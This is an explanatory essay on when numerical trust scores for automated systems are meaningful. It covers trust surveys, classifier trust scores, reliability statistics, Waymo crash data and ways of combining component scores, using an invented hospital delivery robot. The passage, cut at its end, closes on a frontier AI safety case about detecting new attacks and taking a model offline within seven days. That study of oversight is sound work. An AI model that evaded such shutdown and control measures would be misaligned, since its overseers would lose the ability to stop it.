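# When to use numerical trust scores for automated systems, and when to rely on expert judgement

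## Trust, trustworthiness and trust scores

Trust in an automated system is a person's willingness to depend on it when something is at stake. A system is trustworthy if it does what people rely on it to do and they can check that it does. Researchers have studied the relation between trust and trustworthiness since the 1970s, at first for industrial and military control systems and more recently for software that learns from data. A trust score is a number meant to express the trustworthiness of a system or part of one.

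People can trust an automated system more or less than its trustworthiness warrants. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, recount how the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators refused automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. Reliance also depends on workload, time pressure and operators' confidence in their own skill, so an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on.

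Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, describe a deadlier case. In Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The operators had the time and the means to stop both engagements, but their training had taught them to trust the system. Tests before the war had included hundreds of simulated aircraft trajectories, whereas the war brought tens of thousands of friendly flights, many with features that no test had contained. The system's success against missiles had encouraged unwarranted confidence in how it would perform around aircraft. Evidence that a system is trustworthy holds for the operating conditions in which it was gathered, meaning the range of places, tasks and users it covered.

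### A delivery robot and its parts

Suppose a hospital is considering a robot to carry medicines and samples between wards. The robot and all its figures are invented. The system has four components, including the human operator. A component is any part of the system that someone can assess separately.

| Component | What it does | Invented record |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detector | Recognises people, beds and trolleys in the robot's path | Handled 990 of 1,000 test encounters |
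| Brakes | Stop the robot | 3,000 stops, no failure |
| Request planner | Turns a typed request into a list of stops and errands | 16 of 20 judged requests right |
| Remote operator | Takes over when the robot is stuck or in doubt | 36 of 40 takeovers in time |

The brakes' record is a computed measure, meaning that a fixed rule applied to recorded data produces the number and nobody has to judge the individual case. The operator's record is also a computed measure, because clock readings determine whether a takeover came in time. The planner is harder to score. It is built on a language model, a program trained on large quantities of text, and staff write to it in ordinary words. Someone who knows the hospital has to judge whether it interpreted them properly, so its 16 out of 20 is a tally of expert judgements, even when written as 80%. An expert judgement is an assessment by a person with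 relevant knowledge, and it may take the form of a sentence, a grade or a probability.

Ground truth is a later or independent fact used to check a score or a judgement, such as whether the robot hit the trolley or whether the insulin reached the right ward. Such facts are clear and easy to collect for the brakes, but for the planner they may arrive late, and sometimes they stay in dispute because two experienced nurses can read the same request differently.

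### Three numbers with one name

If the hospital asks for the robot's trust score, it could get a questionnaire result, a count of operators' actions, or an estimate of how likely the robot is to be right.

A trust questionnaire's result describes the people who filled it in. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) laid the groundwork for the most widely used questionnaire, in which respondents rate twelve statements, such as "I am confident in the system", from 1 to 7. These ratings may be too favorable, since *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* reports that the original scale is skewed toward positive answers. The HRI Scale Database, a collection of questionnaires for research on people and robots, lists a 19-item alternative, *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025). Its items include "The system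 works reliably", "I already know similar systems" and "The developers are trustworthy", so a single total would mix an opinion of the machine with the respondent's past experience and an opinion of the developers. Razin and Alexander report that more than 60 trust surveys have been proposed, of very uneven quality.

If the hospital logged how often the remote operator overrides the robot, a low rate could mean that the robot makes few mistakes or that the operator misses them. The rate is therefore not a direct measure of trust, although counts of behaviour look more objective. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of people who made decisions with advice from AI. Eight of the studies reported how often people agreed with the advice, and eight reported how often people changed their first answer after seeing it. Neither measure shows whether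 the advice was right. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) cites earlier reviews that also warn against taking reliance as a direct measure of trust. A hospital should want appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measuring this requires the ground truth as well as the operator's log.

In machine learning, "trust score" has a technical meaning that doesn't involve the user's attitude. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, gave the name to a number attached to a single prediction of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes such as "person" or "trolley". Their method compares the classifier's answer with the classes of similar examples whose labels are known, and close agreement gives a high score. In their experiments, this score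 separated correct from incorrect predictions better than the classifier's own confidence did. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) replaced the fixed comparison with a learned one and proposed accepting a prediction when the score is high and turning to a human expert when it is low. The 2018 score remains in use, for example in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025). It ranks predictions by how likely they are to be right, but it is not a probability. It also applies to a single prediction, unlike the invented figure of 990 out of 1,000, which summarises a detector's whole test record.

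*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 43 papers from two AI-ethics conferences and found that researchers conflate measuring trust with measuring trustworthiness. Some of the papers used rating scales, some counted agreement with the AI, and others reported technical figures such as precision. Thirty-four of the papers described no explicit step to verify or validate what they had measured.

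Recording a machine's state separately from people's trust ratings lets researchers see whether trust falls when the machine errs, which a combined number would hide. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a chatbot trust testbed that logs the machine's side of each step and the participant's ratings as separate entries. Each record pairs the machine's current state with the participant's state from the previous step, so a participant's reaction to a mistake appears in the next record.

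### From operators' trust to the Trust V

Lee and See recount that the engineer Thomas Sheridan argued as early as 1975 that trust might govern dealings between people and automation much as it governs dealings between people. Muir and Moray studied this idea in two experiments, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), in which operators supervised a simulated industrial process. The operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed to them. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

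Sheridan drew up seven attributes of trust for military command systems. Decades later, in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, Sheridan (2019) assigned five of them to the automation (statistical reliability, usefulness, robustness, understandability and communication of what it will do next) and two to the user (familiarity and dependence). Their relative importance varies with the case. Sheridan regards reliability as critical, and almost everything else as irrelevant, for the mechanism that shuts down a nuclear reactor, whereas a buyer may return a coffee machine that works fine because of its colour and gaudy design.

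Palmer, Selwyn and Zwillinger, engineers at the defence company Raytheon, tried to turn lists of this kind into a procedure. Their chapter "The 'Trust V'", published in 2016 in the Springer volume *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems*, adapts the V-model of systems engineering. On the left arm of the V, engineers break the requirements for a whole system into requirements for smaller and smaller parts. On the right arm, they test the parts, then the assemblies, then the finished system. The Trust V adds methods to these stages that might give people grounds for trust. For example, if operators will want to ask the system why it did something, the designers have to record the reasons for its requirements from the start, because adding the ability later is likely to cost too much. A large table organises the methods by 18 "trust dimensions", such as reliability, understandability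 and the ability to cope with an adversary, and by the stages of a system's life.

On measurement they were modest. They knew of no absolute measure of trust and concluded that one can measure only changes in it. They sorted their measures into three categories:

- **Passive** measures accumulate during normal work, with no effort from the operator. An example is the share of the time in which the operator chooses not to override the system.
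- **Active** measures require the operator to do something extra, however small, such as marking the system's answers with a "like".
- **Historical** measures come from the analysis of past operations and sometimes need subject-matter experts. An example is how often the system, left to itself, took an action that an expert approves.

Measuring only changes makes sense for trust, which has no natural zero or unit, but a change still needs interpretation. If the delivery robot's operator overrides it less often in June than in March, the operator may trust it more, the robot may have improved, the routes may have become easier, or the operator may have stopped watching. The paper acknowledges this difficulty with the note "desire increase?" next to one measure, how often operators consult the system's own trust diagnostics.

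Their table also lists false-alarm rates and the mean time between failures as measures of trust. These are properties of the machine, with units, and one can state them without waiting for a change. The historical example also concerns what the system did, so it is evidence of trustworthiness, and it relies on an expert to judge which actions were right. The framework's three categories describe how someone collects a measure, but not whether the result describes the user or the system.

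There is little evidence for the framework itself. One of its methods, a running commentary by the system on its own operation, was tried in a prototype for detecting attacks by swarms of small boats. In a survey, users said they wanted the feature and reported more confidence in the system, but a survey of that kind cannot show whether the extra confidence was justified.

### Whose trust, and in what

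Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, criticised the Trust V by name for its talk of "building trust in". Tate argues that trust, unlike the accuracy of a watch, depends on other people, and that no current design method can produce it in advance. Different groups also need different kinds of trust. A military commander needs justified confidence that a system is fit to deploy, the operator needs to rely on it in the right situations, and the public wants to know that it stays within ethical limits. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicised that the captain's wife was on the first flight, which might reassure passengers but gave a regulator no evidence that the aircraft was safe.

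Part of this dispute is about words. Palmer and colleagues say in a footnote that a system cannot strictly "have trust", and they expect users to come to trust it only after suitable experience. But Tate is still right on the substantive point that designers have to test with real users to find out which information leads to appropriate reliance, and that the answer will differ between audiences. A single trust score for everybody is therefore suspect, however it is calculated.

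Tate proposes to define a trustworthy system as one that meets three conditions. It dependably does its job well when used correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things when used correctly, and the people who work with it dependably use it correctly. The last condition is easy to neglect. Tate cites software for reading medical images that improved doctors' detection of cancer in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in clinical practice. To show that a system meets the conditions, Tate recommends an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is trustworthy enough for a stated use. Test figures then serve as evidence for particular claims, which are addressed to the people who have to accept them.

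Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues (2026) focus more on measurement in *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*. They gathered 128 works on trustworthiness and found no agreed list of measurable characteristics. They suggest two pillars, ability and assessability. Ability is the system's capacity to do dependably what its makers intend, and it covers validity, reliability, safety, security and resilience. Assessability is how far the people concerned can examine that behaviour and justify their confidence in it, and it covers transparency, explainability, interpretability and accountability. Benevolence, a standard ingredient of trust between people, is not a separate pillar because, they argue, a machine cannot intend good.

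Each characteristic comes with possible metrics, such as recovery time for resilience or users' understanding scores for interpretability. Choosing which characteristics to measure is a judgement made before any score is computed, and the choice depends on whose trust is being assessed. When the researchers applied the model to owners of a robot vacuum cleaner, they dropped safety, security and accountability, which they judged not directly relevant to an owner's trust, and added privacy because some vacuums have cameras. A certification agency would want the three dropped characteristics included.

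The model still awaits empirical validation, and its authors acknowledge that metrics for assessability are less standardised than those for ability. It also has no obvious place for Tate's third condition. In the delivery robot that condition matters a good deal: four of the 40 invented takeovers came too late, and a late takeover can defeat a sound detector and sound brakes. Treating the operator as a component keeps those four cases in view. (Whether a computer should score the operator is a separate matter.)

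### What to ask of a score

Before the hospital acts on a number for the robot or one of its components, it needs to answer four questions. The first is whether the number is feasible, given the evidence. Three thousand stops are a substantial record, but 20 judged requests are a small one. The second is whether the number is accurate, meaning that it agrees with the ground truth on the hospital's own wards as well as in the test corridor. The third is whether it is interpretable, so that a ward manager who reads "90%" for the operator understands that one takeover in ten came late, and plans for it. The fourth is whether an expert would do better. A pharmacist who reads the planner's four wrong answers might see that they share a cause, which "80%" does not show. It is less clear what an expert's opinion would add to the brakes' log.

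## Deciding whether there is enough evidence for a number

The hospital can calculate a success rate for any component, however short the record, by dividing successes by trials. This rate estimates the chance that the component will work next time only if four conditions hold. Someone must be able to recognise a failure. The trials must be many and close to independent, meaning that the outcome of one is little help in predicting the next. The test conditions must match those of use. The system must stay the same throughout the trials.

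### How each condition breaks down

Failures are harder to recognise in the planner than in the brakes. If two nurses would mark the same plan differently, another judge might have counted 14 or 18 of the planner's answers as correct instead of 16. The clearest signs of this problem are disagreement between judges and complaints about errands that the log lists as successes. Road crashes raise the same difficulty, because someone has to decide whether each crash counts against the automated car. For example, Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV driver who tried to get round a driverless Waymo taxi on a freeway and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell to the road below.

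Trials are not independent when many of them repeat one situation. A technician who tests brakes by making 3,000 stops on the same dry floor with the same load has tested only one situation. If the brakes have a weakness, the failures will tend to cluster on one day or one ramp, so the useful number of trials is closer to the number of different situations than to the number of stops.

The signs of a mismatch between test and use are failure rates that differ from ward to ward, or events on the wards that are missing from the test log. The Patriot's testers, for example, had not simulated friendly flights. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert one site's figure into another's. A change in the system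 itself is easier to spot because the version number changes, and sometimes the failure rate jumps too.

Most of these problems don't show in a record with no failures, because there are no failures to bunch together or to differ between wards. So for the brakes, the hospital has to check on which dates and floors the testers made the 3,000 stops, with what loads, and with which version of the software.

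### What a record without failures supports

Suppose that a component fails with the same probability p on every trial. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes, so one can look for the value of p at which a clean record would have a chance of only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

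This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For the robot's brakes, 3,000 clean stops bound the failure rate at 0.000998, which supports the claim "below 1 in 1,000". The claim "below 1 in a million" needs about 3 million clean stops, which would take 41 years to collect at 200 stops a day (another invented figure). The weaker claim offers little reassurance, because a robot that only just met it could still have a brake failure about every five days. It makes sense to decide first what failure rate is acceptable on the wards, and then work out how many trials that rate requires.

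The 95% means that if the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, fewer than one test programme in twenty would produce 3,000 clean stops. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, which would also depend on what one believed about the brakes beforehand. The level of confidence is a choice. Kalra and Paddock (2016) mention in *Driving to Safety* that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components. At that level the 3 in the formula falls to 0.7, and the same stops support "below 1 in 4,300".

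A single failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, so one failure in 3,000 stops would support only a failure rate below 1 in 630.

Estimating a component's failure rate takes fewer trials if it fails more often. Ten failures in 1,000 encounters are enough for a rough estimate of the detector's failure rate in the test corridor. The planner succeeded on 16 of 20 requests. Even if the judges agree on every request, that result is compatible with true success rates from about 56% to 94%, so the observed 80% is of little use to the hospital for planning.

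### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

Some systems have to be much more reliable than a delivery robot. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one catastrophic failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

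In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate by testing that a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy on a test bench would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

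Engineers repair each fault as they find it and fit a curve to the improvement, hoping to predict when the program will be good enough. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which the failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as testers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

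Littlewood and Strigini explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Testing reveals the faults that cause frequent failures early, and the remaining faults rarely cause failures and are hard to find. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose nearly fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They calculate that someone with no prior knowledge of a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing.

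Butler and Finelli describe an exception. Testers can speed up the testing of a system that receives few inputs in normal use, because the number of inputs matters more than the number of hours. If a system gets one input a month and testers can try ten a second, they can reach the one-in-a-billion target in 16 days. Flight-control software already handles ten or more inputs every second in ordinary flight, so there is little room to speed up its testing. For the robot, testers can't speed up a mechanical stop, but they could test the software that decides when to brake on millions of simulated trolleys.

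Almost two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible, but pointed out that testers now had to trust the simulator and the program that decides whether each of several million answers was right. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on what anyone can demonstrate. They said the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence laboratory, takes a compatible view in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a firm that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

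Regulators have had to make decisions without a reliability figure. According to *Design for Validation*, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320 although the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the aircraft's software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini would prefer a less stringent requirement, set openly as a political decision about acceptable risk, to claims that go beyond what the technical evidence can prove.

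### Driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock did the same arithmetic for roads. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and three divided by that rate is 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover that distance without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no more deadly than people. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. More ambitious claims need far more driving:

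| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Rate 20% better than the human rate (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

They concluded that developers could not settle the matter with test drives before releasing the cars to the public. A larger fleet would need less time, though. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in six weeks, and called widespread deployment the true test. That test would make the public part of the experiment.

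That test is now well under way. The robotaxi company Waymo publishes its crash record, and by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 50 million more than Waymo (2026) reported for the end of March. The company compares this record with that of human drivers in the same cities, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, and Waymo's cars had about three. For crashes with any reported injury, the figures are roughly 1,020 for human drivers and 180 for Waymo.

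Chance cannot explain differences this large. There are also enough miles to assess pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists separately, and their injury crashes were down by 93%, 86% and 82%. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurers' research body IIHS, similarly found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Kalra and Paddock's figures are so high partly because they assume a 20% improvement, and an 80% improvement takes far less driving to detect.

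Waymo's record is still too short to support a number for deaths. Waymo acknowledges this and does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category. Its total is very close to 275 million miles, but that distance is enough only if there have been no deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. There is also too little data for some types of crash. Waymo had 9 head-on collisions that set off an airbag, while 13 would be expected at the human rate, and that difference could easily be luck.

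One can apply the rule of three directly to the cities where Waymo reports no crash with a serious injury or death:

| City | Miles driven (millions) | Upper bound, 3/n (crashes per million miles) | Human rate (crashes per million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The absence of such crashes is convincing evidence in Los Angeles but weak evidence in Atlanta, where the human rate predicts only about two. Austin is a close call. Waymo's own two-sided intervals use 3.7 instead of 3, which raises Austin's bound to about 0.175, no longer below the human rate. The zeros are also provisional, because Waymo marks a case as unknown until it has the police report.

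The four conditions hold only partly. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, but only those that involve contact with its own car, so the comparison omits a collision between two other vehicles swerving around a taxi. It also omits freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports a similar concern from analysts, who note that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. A good average can also hide problems. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, gives the example of risk shifting from one group of people to another.

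### Evidence from outside the test

Testing looks so weak in these calculations partly because they include no prior knowledge about the brakes. The hospital may know a good deal about them before testing, for instance because other machines have used the same model for years. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires the assessor to say how plausible every possible failure rate is, and few people can do that honestly.

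Conservative Bayesian inference makes do with less. The assessor states a single belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most ε", and the calculation fills in the rest in the least favourable way. It places the whole 90% exactly at ε, and the other 10% just above b, the rate that the hospital wants to rule out. Writing θ for the initial confidence, the confidence that the rate is no higher than b after n clean trials is at least

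θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that the brakes fail at most once in 10,000 stops. After 3,000 clean stops, the hospital can be more than 99% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. Now suppose the target is 1 in a million and the engineer is 90% sure of 1 in 10 million. The same 3,000 stops leave confidence in the target at 90.0%, so the tests have added practically nothing. Littlewood and Strigini used a different calculation and also found that anyone claiming a median life of a million hours after a thousand-hour test essentially has to believe the claim before testing starts.

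The result then depends on the engineer's grounds for the initial 90%. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for when those grounds are a maker's past successes. If the engineer starts with no knowledge of the maker's success rate, and all n earlier products met the target, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight successes out of eight. Someone must also have established that each of those eight products met the target, and the new product must resemble them. This may be possible for brakes with a long service history, but Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software, and a planner built on a new language model has hardly any history.

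Stress testing makes each trial harder so that engineers can learn more from it. If the brakes hold with twice the normal load on a wet ramp, engineers can reasonably expect them to hold with the normal load on a dry floor. This inference depends on engineers knowing which stresses matter and on performance declining smoothly as those stresses grow. Neither condition usually holds for software, Littlewood and Strigini argue, because it fails on particular combinations of events that nobody would pick out as stressful. They therefore regard stress tests of software mainly as a way of finding bugs. The same caution applies when testers invent awkward requests for the planner. If the planner fails on 30 out of 100, the hospital can study those failures, but it can't derive a failure rate for the wards without knowing how often staff make requests like those.

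Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is good evidence about crashes that people cause, but it cannot cover crashes that only software would cause, because the sample contains none.

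Testers can forecast a language model's rare failures in a way they can't for brakes, because the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If they have access to those probabilities, they can calculate how likely the planner is to give a particular wrong answer to a particular request, even if the chance is one in a million and they would never see it happen. They can then find the highest failure probability in samples of 10, 100 and 1,000 requests, and extend the trend to the number of requests they expect in a year of use.

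A forecast like this needs far fewer trials than waiting for failures. It assumes that testers can describe the bad answers beforehand, that future requests will come from the same mixture as the sample, and that the trend continues beyond the data. The second assumption is the most likely to fail in a hospital, where a new ward or a new drug brings new requests. The rule of three applies to kinds of request as well as to failures. If a sample of 1,000 contains no request of a certain kind, that kind may still make up 0.3% of the traffic, and the planner might get every one of them wrong. To test the third assumption, the hospital could check a forecast for ten times the sample against its own logs within a reasonable time, but not a forecast for a million times the sample. Butler and Finelli's extrapolation to 23 bugs went similarly far beyond its data.

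### Updates and stale evidence

Test evidence applies only to the version tested. When testers find and repair a fault, they cannot ignore the failure and add new test results to the old ones, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do to reliability. In their view, the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time and see no failure caused by the repair.

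Waymo pools the miles driven under all its software releases. It argues that recent miles dominate the total and that splitting the record would weaken the statistics, and both points are fair. The pooled figure shows that the fleet has been safer than human drivers so far, but not whether the next release will be equally safe. Waymo tries to determine that before each release with an assurance case, which it calls a safety case.

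The hospital could still count the brakes' 3,000 stops as evidence after an update if someone can show that the update does not affect braking. The planner's 20 judged requests no longer count once the supplier replaces the underlying language model. Suppliers do not always announce this change, so the contract should require notice. Some systems keep learning during use and never stay the same long enough to be tested. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, recommend monitoring such systems during operation, which would also let a hospital notice a change in accuracy during service.

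### Models too large to compute

Even with good data on every component, it may be impossible to calculate a single trust score for the whole robot. *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (DiLuoffo and Michalson, 2021) found no security measures that cover a robot's hardware, software, learned parts and suppliers together. It also warns that existing methods quickly become too large to compute because so many variables affect one another. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a robot can combine in more than a billion ways, and a complete model needs a probability for each combination.

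DiLuoffo and Michalson's remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable depends directly on only a few others, called its parents. A variable with three yes-or-no parents needs 8 probabilities and one with ten needs 1,024, so they limit the number of parents. This makes the calculation manageable, but whenever modellers leave out a link, they assume that two things do not directly affect each other. That assumption is risky in a robot because, as DiLuoffo and Michalson warn, a component may work as designed on its own but behave differently once it is connected to the rest.

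A smaller network still needs a number for each combination of conditions. Suppose the remote operator's punctuality depends on whether it is night, whether the operator is watching a second robot, and whether the connection is slow. The 40 recorded takeovers would then be spread over eight combinations, an average of five each, and some combinations might have none. The hospital would have to fill those gaps with expert judgement or use a simpler model, whatever rule it used to combine the components' figures.

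## Calculating a score for components and for the whole system

The simplest score for a component is its observed success rate, which is 0.99 for the obstacle detector and 0.80 for the request planner in their invented records. The brakes never failed in 3,000 stops, which supports a lower bound of 0.999 on their success rate at 95% confidence. The hospital can use that bound as their score instead of 1.

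The brakes' score is therefore a cautious bound, while the other two are observed rates, and the true rates could easily be lower. If the hospital used a cautious bound for all three components, the detector would score 0.983 and the planner only 0.60. Using the bound instead of the observed rate changes the brakes' score by only 0.001, but the planner's by 0.2. A report that lists such scores together should state which are bounds and which are observed rates.

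### Keeping the amount of evidence in the score

A success rate of 0.80 looks the same after 20 requests as after 200. Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang invented as an extension of probability, keeps the difference visible. It splits an opinion about a claim into three parts that add up to 1: belief (the evidence for the claim), disbelief (the evidence against it) and uncertainty (the lack of evidence). An industry white paper on connected cars, 5GAA's *A Framework for Dynamic Trustworthiness Assessment in Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (2025), uses the standard way of calculating them from r successes and s failures:

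belief = r / (r + s + W)

disbelief = s / (r + s + W)

uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

W is the prior weight, normally 2. It determines how quickly evidence drives out uncertainty. To get back to a single number, one adds part of the uncertainty to the belief:

expected value = belief + a × uncertainty

Here a is the base rate, the probability one would give the claim without any evidence, normally 0.5.

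| Record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trials | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Planner, 16 of 20 | 0.727 | 0.182 | 0.091 | 0.773 |
| Planner, if it had 160 of 200 | 0.792 | 0.198 | 0.010 | 0.797 |
| Brakes, 3,000 of 3,000 | 0.9993 | 0 | 0.0007 | 0.9997 |

With these default settings, the calculation is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The two imaginary trials lower the planner's 0.80 to 0.773 with 20 real trials, but only to 0.797 with 200. For n trials without failures, the expected value is (n + 1)/(n + 2), the formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to a maker's past products.

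The base rate matters in the same way. If the supplier persuades the hospital to set it at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the planner's expected value after 20 requests rises from 0.773 to 0.809, but after 200 requests it rises by only 0.004.

The three parts are most useful when the expected value is misleading. An untested component and one that failed 100 of 200 trials both have an expected value of 0.5, but their uncertainties are 1 and 0.01. The hospital should test the first component and replace the second.

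Uncertainty in this sense depends only on the number of trials, so the brakes' uncertainty would still be 0.0007 even if the technician had made all 3,000 stops on one dry floor.

### Combining the components

Suppose an errand consists of one request, one obstacle and one stop, and succeeds only if the planner, the detector and the brakes all work. Several methods can combine their scores into one number, and each result measures something different.

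| Rule | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.99 + 0.999 + 0.80) / 3 | 0.930 | How well do the components do on average? |
| Product | 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.80 | 0.791 | How often do all three work, if their failures are unrelated? |
| One minus the summed doubts | 1 − (0.01 + 0.001 + 0.20) | 0.789 | How often do all three work, at the very least? |
| Minimum | lowest of the three | 0.80 | How good is the weakest component? |

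The mean can't be the robot's success rate. The planner alone causes one errand in five to fail, so at most 80% of errands can succeed, yet the mean is 93%. A good component offsets a bad one in the mean, but good brakes don't prevent a delivery to the wrong ward. A robot with no working brakes would still have a mean of 0.60. The mean also depends on how the robot is divided into parts. If the hospital lists the front and rear brakes separately, each with a score of 0.999, the mean rises to 0.947 although the robot is the same.

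A component's doubt is one minus its score, so the planner's doubt is 0.20. The chance that at least one component fails is at most the sum of the doubts, and it equals the sum only if no two components ever fail on the same errand. The robot's success rate is therefore at least 1 minus that sum. It is at most the lowest score, because the robot can't succeed more often than its weakest component does. If the three scores are right, the robot's success rate is between 0.789 and 0.80, however the components' failures are related.

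With these scores, the hospital has no reason to spend time on whether the failures are independent. The accuracy of the planner's score matters far more. Using the cautious scores for all three components lowers the product from 0.791 to 0.59. Even then, the hospital can't be 95% confident in the result. Each of the three bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, and these chances add up to 15%, which leaves 85% confidence that all three bounds hold.

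The units need as much care as the rule. The detector's score is a rate per encounter, the brakes' a rate per stop and the planner's a rate per request. If a typical errand involves 20 obstacles and 20 stops, the hospital has to multiply the detector's and brakes' scores by themselves 20 times:

0.99^20 × 0.999^20 × 0.80 = 0.64

More than a third of the errands would then go wrong at some point. Whether the failures are independent also starts to matter, because the lower bound is now 0.58 while the upper bound is still 0.80. If the detector misses one particular kind of trolley, its failures will cluster on the few errands that involve such trolleys, and the true figure will be nearer the upper bound.

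The remote operator, who took over in time in 36 of 40 cases, should not be included in this product. Multiplying by 0.90 would lower it from 0.791 to 0.712, wrongly implying that a backup operator makes the robot less reliable. The calculation has to start from the errors that reach the operator. If every wrong plan led to a call for help and the operator corrected nine out of ten, the planner and operator together would succeed on 98% of requests. But the robot doesn't call for help when it confidently takes insulin to the wrong ward, and the 40 recorded takeovers include only cases where it did call.

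### Long arguments and small doubts

Assessors can also combine scores for the claims that make up an assurance case, by giving each claim a probability and working up to the claim at the top. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, on part of an argument that an advanced AI model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They compare this kind of confidence to a weather forecaster's record. Being 95% confident in the forecast "It will be sunny tomorrow" means that such forecasts from this person come true 95% of the time.

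The part they chose claims that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline: one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety argument and one to switch the model off. Each step rests on evidence and needs a side-claim that the evidence is good enough, for instance that a rehearsal of the shutdown resembles a real one. A further side-claim links the three steps to the conclusion, which therefore depends on seven probabilities.

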